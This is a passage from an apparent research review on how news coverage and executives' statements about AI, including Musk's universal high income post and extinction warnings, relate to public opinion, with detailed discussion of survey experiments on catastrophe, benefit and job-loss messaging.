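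### One post and its coverage

Because Musk owns X, he can publish statements there without going through a reporter or editor. In a post of just over 40 words on 17 April 2026, he called universal high income, paid through federal checks, the best response to unemployment caused by AI and predicted that it would not cause inflation. He then pinned the post to the top of his account, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*. The post gave no payment amount, start date or conditions.

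International Business Times' *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks* (2026) reported that the post had more than 11 million views that day. The Washington Times (2026), in an article it says AI helped write, reported more than 32 million views and 126,000 likes "within hours", or about one like for every 250 views. If every view had come from a different American adult, the post would have reached about 12% of the country's adults by then. The true share was certainly lower, because X has users around the world and one person can view a post several times. A view also means only that the post appeared on a screen, not that anyone read it.

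News outlets then described the post in incompatible ways. The Washington Times wrote that Musk wanted payments for Americans "displaced by artificial intelligence", while eWeek described significant, recurring checks for every citizen. These policies would have very different costs. The word "universal" supports eWeek's reading, but Musk had not mentioned recurring payments, and eWeek also changed his "best way" to the "only way". *Έλον Μασκ* (2026), on the Greek site enikos.gr, reported that AI and robotics would increase the money supply, which would fund the checks, whereas Musk had written that they would increase the supply of goods. The site also reproduced the original post in English, so some readers could have spotted the mistake.

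Outlets differed even more in how they presented one critic. Fox Business wrote that "many economists" disagreed with Musk, so a reader could conclude that the economics profession had rejected the idea. But the only economist it quoted was Sanjeev Sanyal, the former adviser to India's finance ministry, and its other sceptic runs an AI company. NDTV's *Elon Musk Reveals 'Best Way' To Deal With Mass Unemployment* quoted the same words from Sanyal but attributed them to "one user", so a reader could take them for the opinion of an unknown person on the internet.

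Three days later, HNGN's *Elon Musk Suggests Federal 'Universal High Income' to Combat Job Losses* (2026) repeated the claim about "many economists" and again named only Sanyal. HNGN had taken the article from another site, and it drew on Fox Business and an Indian newspaper. The Greek report relied on Forbes. Someone who read all these articles might think several newsrooms had confirmed the story, but they were all repeating the same post, and some were repeating one another.

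Headlines also framed the post differently. Straight Arrow News' *Elon Musk wants the government to pay you* continued "when his robots take your job", which emphasized Musk's commercial interest. Audacy wrote that he promised universal high income would solve "our issues with AI", although his post dealt only with unemployment. The headline of Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots* (2026) left out the message, but the article presented both Musk's and Sanyal's views and concluded that neither side could yet prove its case.

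A famous speaker can make news by repeating himself, as Musk did with universal high income. Straight Arrow News wrote that he first suggested the plan in 2023 but did not fully endorse it until April. The basic-income writer Widerquist (2026), in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, thought Musk was making much the same brief comment as before, but answered it because Musk is so powerful and influential. In June, *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026) again reported government payments as a proposal from Musk. Musk returned to universal high income at the White House in September.

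The coverage is weak evidence of what the public thought. Nearly all the reactions that Fox Business, NDTV and The Washington Times quoted came from X, where journalists picked from the replies of people who had chosen to respond. Several replies raised points that Musk had left out. One critic worried that a government could withhold the checks for political reasons, and another that money would not replace the sense of purpose people get from work.

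### Who and what the news features

Researchers use content analysis to measure how often executives dominate the news. They collect many articles, since one post cannot show how often this happens, and sort them by source or theme.

The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. According to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), 33% of the articles were based on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the share based on academic sources and six times the share based on government sources. Nearly 60% of articles focused on new products, announcements or other company initiatives, and 12% mentioned Musk. Journalists often presented AI as a solution to public problems and rarely asked whether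 it was the best one. The study's lead author, J. Scott Brennen, pointed to cuts in specialist science and technology reporting, which leave fewer journalists able to test companies' claims.

In early 2023, danger was the most common theme in British headlines about AI. Roe and Perkins collected 671 such headlines from 1 January to 30 May. They classed 248 (37%) as warnings of "impending danger" and 173 (26%) as explanations of what AI is or does. They left 32 unclassified, and the other 218 covered criminal uses, benefits, jokes and reporters' own experiments with chatbots, so fewer than a third of all headlines could have been mainly about benefits. Danger was a common theme in left-wing, right-wing and centrist papers.

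The two studies do not show that British news went from promoting AI to fearing it, because the first examined whole articles and the second only headlines. An article with an alarming headline can still rely on a chief executive, who may be the one giving the warning. Roe and Perkins also stopped collecting headlines on the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so their sample misses nearly all the coverage of it. The warnings they counted were already common before most of the executives signed. According to a University of Nottingham blog post on the British press, existential risk from AI was a major talking point by the end of that May. The post mentions a cartoon that joked about AI killing everyone within two years.

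Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) examined 5,846 articles from widely read English-language news sites over the year centred on ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after the launch. Coverage focused increasingly on experts and political leaders, and linked AI more closely with danger. Executives could still have appeared more often even if their share of the coverage fell, since half the previous share of ten times as many articles would be five times as many articles.

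Commercial incentives may explain why both extremes attract coverage. In 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The scholars thought stories about AI were polarised between threats and miracle solutions, and they blamed the media, science fiction writers and big technology companies. Chubb and her colleagues argue that stories about everyday uses of AI get less space because they are less sensational and attract less advertising money. The interviews recorded the scholars' impressions and did not measure coverage.

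All this evidence comes from 2023 or earlier, so it cannot show what share of AI news came from executives in 2026, when their calls for a slowdown were major news.

### Does coverage make AI a public priority?

According to agenda-setting theory, which Roe and Perkins use in their study, news coverage influences which issues people consider important. If so, the surge in AI coverage after ChatGPT's launch should have made AI seem more important to the public. Data from searches and surveys can help test this.

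*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) uses Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety's statement appeared. The timing suggests that the statement prompted people to search, but academics signed it alongside executives, so the effect cannot be attributed to the executives alone. Interest then faded, and even the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on searches.

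A smaller peak in August 2025 had a different cause. Searches for "AI suicide" had risen sharply after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero until then, rose at the same time. The coverage of his death therefore seems to have created more interest in regulation than years of warnings about extinction had.

Google Trends shows how popular a search is relative to other searches, not how many people made it. Someone who reads a full article about extinction may not need to search for it, and someone who does search may type "will AI kill us" instead. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search patterns are volatile and do not necessarily predict lasting political action. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. All four authors argue that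 campaigners should focus on everyday harms.

The foundation's June 2025 survey measured salience more directly. It covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among others. Yet 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, and 60% about its effect on relationships.

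The ranking may understate AI's importance because AI's effects overlap with other problems. A respondent who ranks unemployment first may be thinking of jobs lost to AI. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people tend to see AI as one of several pressures that make life less stable. An executive's warning about jobs could therefore raise concern about unemployment without moving AI up the list.

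The low ranking does not disprove agenda-setting either, since AI may have ranked even lower before ChatGPT. The survey and search data predate Amodei's call for a slowdown and the AI security incidents of 2026, so they cannot show whether those events made AI more salient.

### Media habits and views of AI

Another approach is to compare people who use different media. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, measured media use in a panel of American adults in March 2023 and the panel's views of AI scientists in February 2024 and February 2025. Respondents rated the scientists from 1 to 5 on 13 points, such as competence and trustworthiness. The scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences, at about 2.3 in both years.

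Media habits and political ideology together explained 16.5% of the variation in overall ratings of AI scientists in 2024 and 6.7% in 2025, compared with 49.1% of the variation in views of climate scientists. For AI scientists, ideology alone explained about 7% in 2024 and 2% in 2025, so media habits added only about 10 percentage points in 2024 and 5 in 2025.

People who used centrist news more rated AI scientists slightly higher, by 0.11 points in 2024 and 0.09 points in 2025 for each extra point on the media use scale. Heavier social media users also gave slightly higher ratings. If alarming headlines strongly damaged views of AI scientists, heavy news users should have rated them lower, though other differences between heavy and light users could hide such an effect.

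Those differences also prevent the study from showing what causes what. In a hypothetical sample of 500 graduates and 500 non-graduates, 60% of the graduates and 20% of the non-graduates follow AI news. Whether or not they follow it, 40% of the graduates and 20% of the non-graduates like AI. Overall, 35% of those who follow the news like AI, compared with about 27% of those who don't. This gap of about 8 points exists even though the news has changed nobody's mind. Researchers can adjust for education if they measure it, but not for a trait they haven't measured, such as curiosity about technology.

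Opinions about AI can also influence media use, because people who already like or fear AI may choose media that match their views. Walter and colleagues measured media use first, but this does not rule out that possibility, since both habits and opinions may have formed years earlier. They call for further research on whether the relationship is causal.

The study also measured which media people used, but not which statements they saw. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that Fox News often mentioned Musk in its early coverage of chatbots, but a regular Fox viewer in the panel could have missed those reports. Panel members could also have read Musk's posts on X without ever watching Fox.

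## Experiments on stories of catastrophe and of benefit

Several teams have tested how people respond to stories of catastrophe and benefit like those AI leaders tell. In these experiments, unlike in studies of media habits, the researchers know which messages people saw. None varied the speaker; a later section covers experiments that name executives.

### Five headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes the largest of these tests. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments through Prolific, a website that pays people to join research studies. The first experiment included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part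 in more than one, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

Each experiment had four main groups. Three groups read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, harms AI already causes, or AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone between newspapers would not affect the answers. Because the control group read nothing, some of the difference between it and the group that read about catastrophe could come simply from being reminded of AI.

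Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and benefits. The February experiment asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later realised this wording might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. From May, they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The June experiment used all three measures, which they call capability, likelihood and impact.

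In June, people in every group thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and less likely to cause it. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally. The catastrophe headlines therefore reached people who were already more concerned about present harms.

The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the average answer. "P" is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

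| Belief | Experiment | Scale | Change | P | P, adjusted for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AI can cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| AI can cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
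| AI can cause immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Immediate harms are likely | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harms are likely | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The clearest result is that catastrophe headlines strengthened the belief that AI can cause existential harm, by 0.25 to 0.28 points on the five-point scale. A change of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step and the rest not moving. The effect is modest, though reading five headlines takes only a minute or two. The belief is mainly about what AI could do, and a reader can believe that AI could destroy humanity but still think it won't.

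### Why the ten-point result is weaker

A rise of 0.25 on a five-point scale, which has four steps between its ends, covers about 6% of the scale, while a rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale, which has nine steps, covers about 3%. As a share of the scale, the second effect is therefore about half as large, even though its number is higher.

The ten-point estimate is also imprecise. Its P value of 0.04 implies a 95% range from about 0.01 to 0.6 points. A rise of 6% of the scale would be 0.56 points, which is inside that range, so the two results are consistent. On its own, the ten-point result would be weak evidence that the headlines had any effect.

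It becomes weaker still after the adjustment for multiple tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, which means that they recorded their predictions before collecting the data. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if P is below 0.05. If the headlines had no effect on anything, 69 tests would still produce about

69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

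significant results by luck. An adjustment for multiple tests raises each P value to allow for this. The existential result on the five-point scale survived the adjustment in both experiments, while the ten-point result rose from 0.04 to 0.25. Preregistration does not prevent lucky results, but it does stop researchers from searching the data for a significant result and then claiming to have predicted it.

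### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The experiments tested a common objection to extinction warnings, that they distract people from the harm AI is already doing. The journal Nature made this argument in a 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has called the warnings a diversion used by some of the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also made the objection, saying that AI's current problems deserved full attention.

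Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned such press comments into a formal argument. It claims that talk of extinction has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment in AI.
2. It lets technology executives dominate debates about AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
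4. It leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet.

The argument concludes that these effects draw attention away from present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether the warnings make people less concerned about present harms. The best evidence that they do comes from the May experiment, where catastrophe headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of 10, just short of statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051). In the June experiment, which had more participants, the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points. Half of the May sample was British, and May participants rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, while June participants rated all of them. Either difference, or chance, might explain why the results differed.

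By contrast, in February, reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, and this result held after the adjustment. Perhaps a frightening story about AI makes people warier of AI in general. The June estimates were also positive but too small to distinguish from zero.

The experiments therefore give no consistent sign of distraction, but they don't rule out a small amount. The June estimate for impact is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The paper's title flatly denies distraction, which goes further than this evidence supports. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said more cautiously that the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" occurring at the expense of alertness to present ones.

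### Legislators, funders and journalists

Extinction warnings could draw institutions' attention away from bias even if they never reduced anyone's concern about it. A person can rate both risks at 8 out of 10, but a parliamentary committee with time for one hearing has to choose between them, as does a foundation with one grant to award or an editor with one front page. The experiments did not measure how institutions divide their attention, so testing this version of the objection requires other evidence.

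Swoboda and colleagues examined that evidence and found most of the argument unsupported. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. They think ChatGPT explains the increase more simply than talk of extinction does, since the chatbot's success attracted investors and also raised concerns. They also point out that executives in other industries have long dominated policy debates, usually by downplaying risks, as tobacco companies did.

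They cite legislation in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. This shows that a politician can act on present harms while the risk of extinction from AI is in the news. But legislators spent time on the vetoed bill before it reached him, and a critic could call that a distraction.

Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady as talk of existential risk increased. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the trend doesn't show what would have happened without that talk. If attention to bias doubled after ChatGPT's release but would have tripled without the extinction warnings, the warnings did distract from it. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, for example if work on extinction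 leaves less time for removing biased material from training data. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

Another reply is that the two kinds of risk need not compete. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes the Nature editorial and asks why we shouldn't care about both, and about how they are connected. Trippenbach and colleagues, whose search data appeared in the previous section, list policies that would help with both: safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They argue that public anger over present harms could lead to such rules, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that governments might stop at narrower measures, such as age limits on chatbots, which would do little about extinction.

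### "Social progress" against "Pandora's box"

Hoes and Gilardi's article focuses on the effects of catastrophe headlines. An earlier experiment by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), compared the effects of promises and warnings more directly. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

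All participants read a short definition of AI. One group then read a "social progress" frame, a sentence saying that some people think AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". A second group read a "Pandora's box" frame, which said that some people think AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a control group read neither. Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI altogether. Bingaman and colleagues reverse-scored the answers on a ban and averaged all three answers into a score from 0 to 4, with 4 indicating the strongest support for AI.

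| Text | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both frames | 2.55 |
| Neither (control) | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

Average support was 0.09 points higher among people who read the promise than in the control group, and 0.09 points lower among people who read the warning. With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.12 points, so neither difference was statistically significant on its own, but the 0.18-point difference between the promise and warning groups was. The experiment therefore shows that reading the promise rather than the warning affects support, but it doesn't show whether the promise raises support, the warning lowers it, or both.

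Reading both sentences may be the closest match to hearing an executive predict both abundance and danger. People who did so ended up close to the control group, as we would expect if the promise and the warning cancelled out. But their average did not differ significantly from the average for people who read either sentence alone, so the data do not prove that the two cancelled out.

Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures. Some participants saw none, while others saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, friendly household robots, or the villainous AIs of the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures had no significant effect on their own, but they changed the effect of the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who read the promise beside the voice assistants, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who read the warning beside the film villains. Each combination had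 only about 120 participants, and picking the highest and lowest of 16 averages tends to exaggerate the gap. The result still suggests that an editor's choice of photograph can change how readers respond to an executive's words.

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* also compares progress with risk, in two preregistered online experiments in Germany. In the first, 862 people read a news-style article, and those who read about progress trusted AI more than those who read about risk. In the second, 868 people talked to a chatbot, and the framing worked indirectly. The progress version made people less afraid, and less fearful people judged AI more favourably. The link between fear and judgement is a correlation, because researchers cannot randomly assign a person's level of fear.

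These promises, such as solving many of the world's problems, are much milder than AI leaders' claims of an abundance in which people will never need to work or save again. A reader might find that bigger promise more attractive, less believable, or threatening to a career they enjoy. The difference between the two frames in Bingaman's experiment is therefore a poor guide to the effect of Musk's promise of a universal high income.

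### Longer warnings

A single sentence or five headlines may have less influence than a long article. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. One excerpt suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The researchers compared opinions before and after reading for the 97 people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly.

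Afterwards, participants took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that tests can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. The data fitted a change in views of AI's effect on society about 147,000 times better than no change, and a change in confidence in safety testing about 37 times better. These factors measure the strength of the evidence that answers changed, not how much they changed.

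The survey asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, so some of the change could reflect the new questions. The question about AI's effect on society stayed the same, so there is stronger evidence that the packet made people gloomier about AI. The result was inconclusive for beliefs about whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject closest to the executives' extinction warnings. The evidence favoured no change in beliefs about AI replacing human workers.

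In the larger part of Hou's study, another 718 people read neutral articles that described AI either in human terms, such as saying that models "think", or in mechanical terms. The choice of words made little or no difference to their opinions. By contrast, machine-like wording increased trust in AI in the German news-article experiment. The two studies measured different attitudes in different countries, so both results could be right. Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's claims may matter more than its style. By that reasoning, if an executive stopped describing AI in human terms but kept the same warning, few people would change their opinions.

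### An evening at Harvard

The most intense exposure was a public event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote, compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

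The survey adapted the AI Impacts question on extinction and disempowerment, telling people to assume that companies developed AI largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up one, from 40–60% to 60–80%, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one.

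Estimates rose most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine raised theirs, none lowered it, and the average rose by 12 points. The average rose by 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts became more worried, and two became less worried. If this pattern is real, a warning may have the most effect the first time someone hears the argument, and an executive who repeats it to people who follow AI closely may change few minds. But these groups are small, and people rated their prior knowledge only after the event.

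The audience was self-selected, so the event provides limited evidence about the public. People chose to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 national poll. A sceptical audience might have found the talk less persuasive, or might have had more room to change its mind.

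Of the 129 people who answered the survey before the event, 40 could not be matched to an answer afterwards. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise across all 129 would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

The survey had no control group either. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce 29 rises and only 6 falls, so something probably pushed people's answers up. It could have been Soares's arguments, the mood of the room, or a wish to give the answer he seemed to want. Soares also had an interest in the result, since he gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

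### Messages that people say would make them act

All these studies measured opinions, but campaigners want people to act. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a politician. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

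They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Everyone answered 15 such questions, so each message appeared about 3,500 times in total. In its simplest form, a message's score is

(times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown.

If people put a message first 1,200 times and last 500 times, it would score (1,200 − 500) / 3,500 = 0.2. Because people have to choose between messages, they cannot call every one important, as they could if they rated them one at a time.

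Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last with most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

These scores measure relative appeal. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores balance out across the 18 messages whether all of them inspire people to act or none does. Even if jobs came first and existential risk came last, the scores wouldn't show how many people either message motivates. To measure that, the researchers would have needed to include a control group that saw no message and count how many people in each group then signed a real petition.

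The low score for extinction is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results. Their headlines made people more inclined to believe that AI can cause a catastrophe, while the MaxDiff test measured which messages people thought would move them to act. Someone can accept that extinction is possible and still be more willing to write to a politician about a threat to their job.

People may also predict their own behaviour badly. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. That casts some doubt on whether the winning theme would mobilise them.

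Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons why extinction messages fail: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. The first doesn't fit well with their results, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they scored higher. The lack of personal experience may be a better explanation, since an AI takeover has no equivalent of the pictures of Hiroshima that most people have seen. But the study tested only three messages on each theme, so the extinction messages may have scored lower because they were badly written.

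## Experiments on forecasts of job loss

Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans which messages would make them act, and messages about jobs scored highest. Three survey experiments from 2024 tested whether forecasts of job loss change what people believe, plan to do or want from governments. Participants read forecasts attributed to unnamed experts, a "well-known study" or an invented politician, and none of the experiments named an AI leader as the source.

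### AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups each read that experts expected "transformative AI" to arrive in one of three years (2026, 2030 or 2060) and that it could replace workers from software engineers to nurses. The control group read no timeline. All participants then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, rated their worry, and said whether they supported policies such as job retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

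Together, the three forecasts increased concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Moving the date closer generally affected neither. A longer account, UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), describes the increase in concern as modest and says that people barely changed their views on when jobs would go. It also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but that only the most distant forecast, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss.

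The experiment found no policy effect, but this means only that any effect was probably not large. If the groups were equal, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, the margin of error for comparing two groups that size is about 5.6 percentage points, so the experiment would usually miss a change of 2 or 3 points. The result does fit Zhang's earlier work, though. A 2022 paper that Zhang lists is subtitled "Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences".

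### 14% or 47% of jobs

In *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) varied the share of jobs forecast to be at risk instead of the date. In May and June 2024 they surveyed full-time employees aged 20 to 59 in the United States and Japan, mostly in office and technical occupations. One group read that generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs "in the future", and another read 47%. The final analysis covered 2,399 Americans and 1,726 Japanese.

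Both figures came from research on how many jobs are exposed to automation, which is a weaker claim than replacement. Aoki and colleagues changed the word "exposed" because they thought it was ambiguous. They also withheld the researchers' names, since people trust different sources.

Before reading the figure, the median respondent expected AI to replace 10% of jobs within one year and 30% within ten. Many did not change their estimates afterwards. Even for the ten-year forecast, 59% of Japanese and 46% of American respondents gave the same answer as before. On average, people moved their ten-year estimate by 0.11 points in Japan and 0.07 points in the United States for each point by which the figure they read exceeded their own. The two figures were 33 points apart, so reading 47% instead of 14% raised the expected share of jobs lost by about

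0.11 × 33 ≈ 3.6 points in Japan

0.07 × 33 ≈ 2.3 points in the United States.

Americans who came to expect more job losses also expected weaker short-term demand for their kind of work and thought their jobs would require less skill. The effect on expected demand was stronger among more educated Americans, who also expected companies to invest less, while less educated Americans expected them to invest more.

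In Japan, people who raised their estimates expected higher inflation, which Aoki and colleagues attribute partly to an expected increase in investment. Musk, by contrast, predicts that automation will make prices fall. Japanese respondents also became more willing to use AI at work, with 75% willing in the 47% group and 70% in the 14% group. In the United States, the figure was 63% in both groups. Willingness to learn about AI did not change significantly in either country.

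Aoki and colleagues estimate that each extra point of expected job loss within a year made Japanese respondents 4.9 points more likely to want to use AI, a surprisingly large effect for such a small change in belief. Their method assumes that reading the 47% figure affected willingness only by changing how many jobs people expected to be lost. But the figure may also have made AI seem more powerful, and therefore more useful, to people who did not change their one-year estimate.

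### An invented politician's speech

The largest of the three experiments did find an effect on policy views. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Three groups read a statement by a fictitious politician, and a control group read nothing.

The optimistic politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In a balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Participants could not continue until they had correctly answered questions about the statement.

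Many people were already worried about job loss. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements.

| Statement | Wanting politicians to intervene | Mentioning job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points | −3.0 points |
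| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention from 64% to about 71%, but it did not make people more willing to sign a petition. Support for particular remedies, namely regulation, redistribution and education, rose only slightly, and it did so after all three statements, including the optimistic one. Being reminded of the subject may have been enough to make people choose more policies from the list.

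Only about 3% of participants signed a petition on the website. Of those, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues could not link these signatures to the statements people had read, so the table shows effects on stated intentions.

About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered again, and their policy views no longer differed by which statement they had read. If the groups had shrunk evenly, the margin of error for comparing two of them would be almost 5 points. An effect of 6.7 points had probably faded, but a remaining effect of 2 or 3 points could have gone undetected. Donald Trump's election and the fall of Germany's government between the two surveys may also have drawn people's attention away from AI.

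### Why only one experiment changed policy views

Sample size may be part of the explanation. Battiston and colleagues' experiment had about 3,000 people in each group, which gave it a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points, less than half that of Menon and Zhang's. The smaller experiment could easily miss a 4-point increase, like the one from the balanced statement, that would be clear in the larger one.

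Menon and Zhang's participants read only a forecast, while Battiston's read a forecast followed by a politician's promise to act on it. This difference matters for interpreting executives' warnings, because some of the 6.7-point increase may be a response to the promise. Testing this would require showing one group the forecast alone and another the same forecast with the promise. The studies' questions also differed, and it is easier to agree that politicians should intervene than to support a basic income, which costs money and has well-known opponents.

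Aoki and colleagues found that a single sentence can slightly shift beliefs about job losses. They studied economic expectations and plans, so their results cannot settle the question about policy.

### Why worry might not lead to support for new policies

One possible reason is that people's beliefs about AI are hard to change. Menon and Zhang call them "stubborn". In the American part of Aoki's experiment, people who were confident in their ten-year estimates moved about a third as far towards the figure they read as people who were not. People may also trust their own experience more than forecasts. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that among American workers who use AI, those who use it for ten more hours a week put their chance of losing their job to it about 3 percentage points higher.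 This is a correlation, but it held within broad occupational and demographic groups.

Firmly held beliefs explain why a forecast changes worry only a little, but not why worry would rise while policy views stay the same, unless people hold their policy views even more firmly. Beliefs also did change in Battiston's experiment, where the pessimistic statement increased concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic.

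People may also expect AI to harm others before it harms them. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed Americans and Germans for *The End of Work Feels Near*. A majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* reports a similar pattern for AI's effects in general, with 55% of participants highly concerned about society and only 2.4% more worried about themselves than about society.

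People can want the government to help others even when they don't feel more at risk themselves. The pessimistic statement in Battiston's experiment increased demand for intervention without making participants think their own jobs were in more danger. Personal risk may affect support for some policies more than others. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution.

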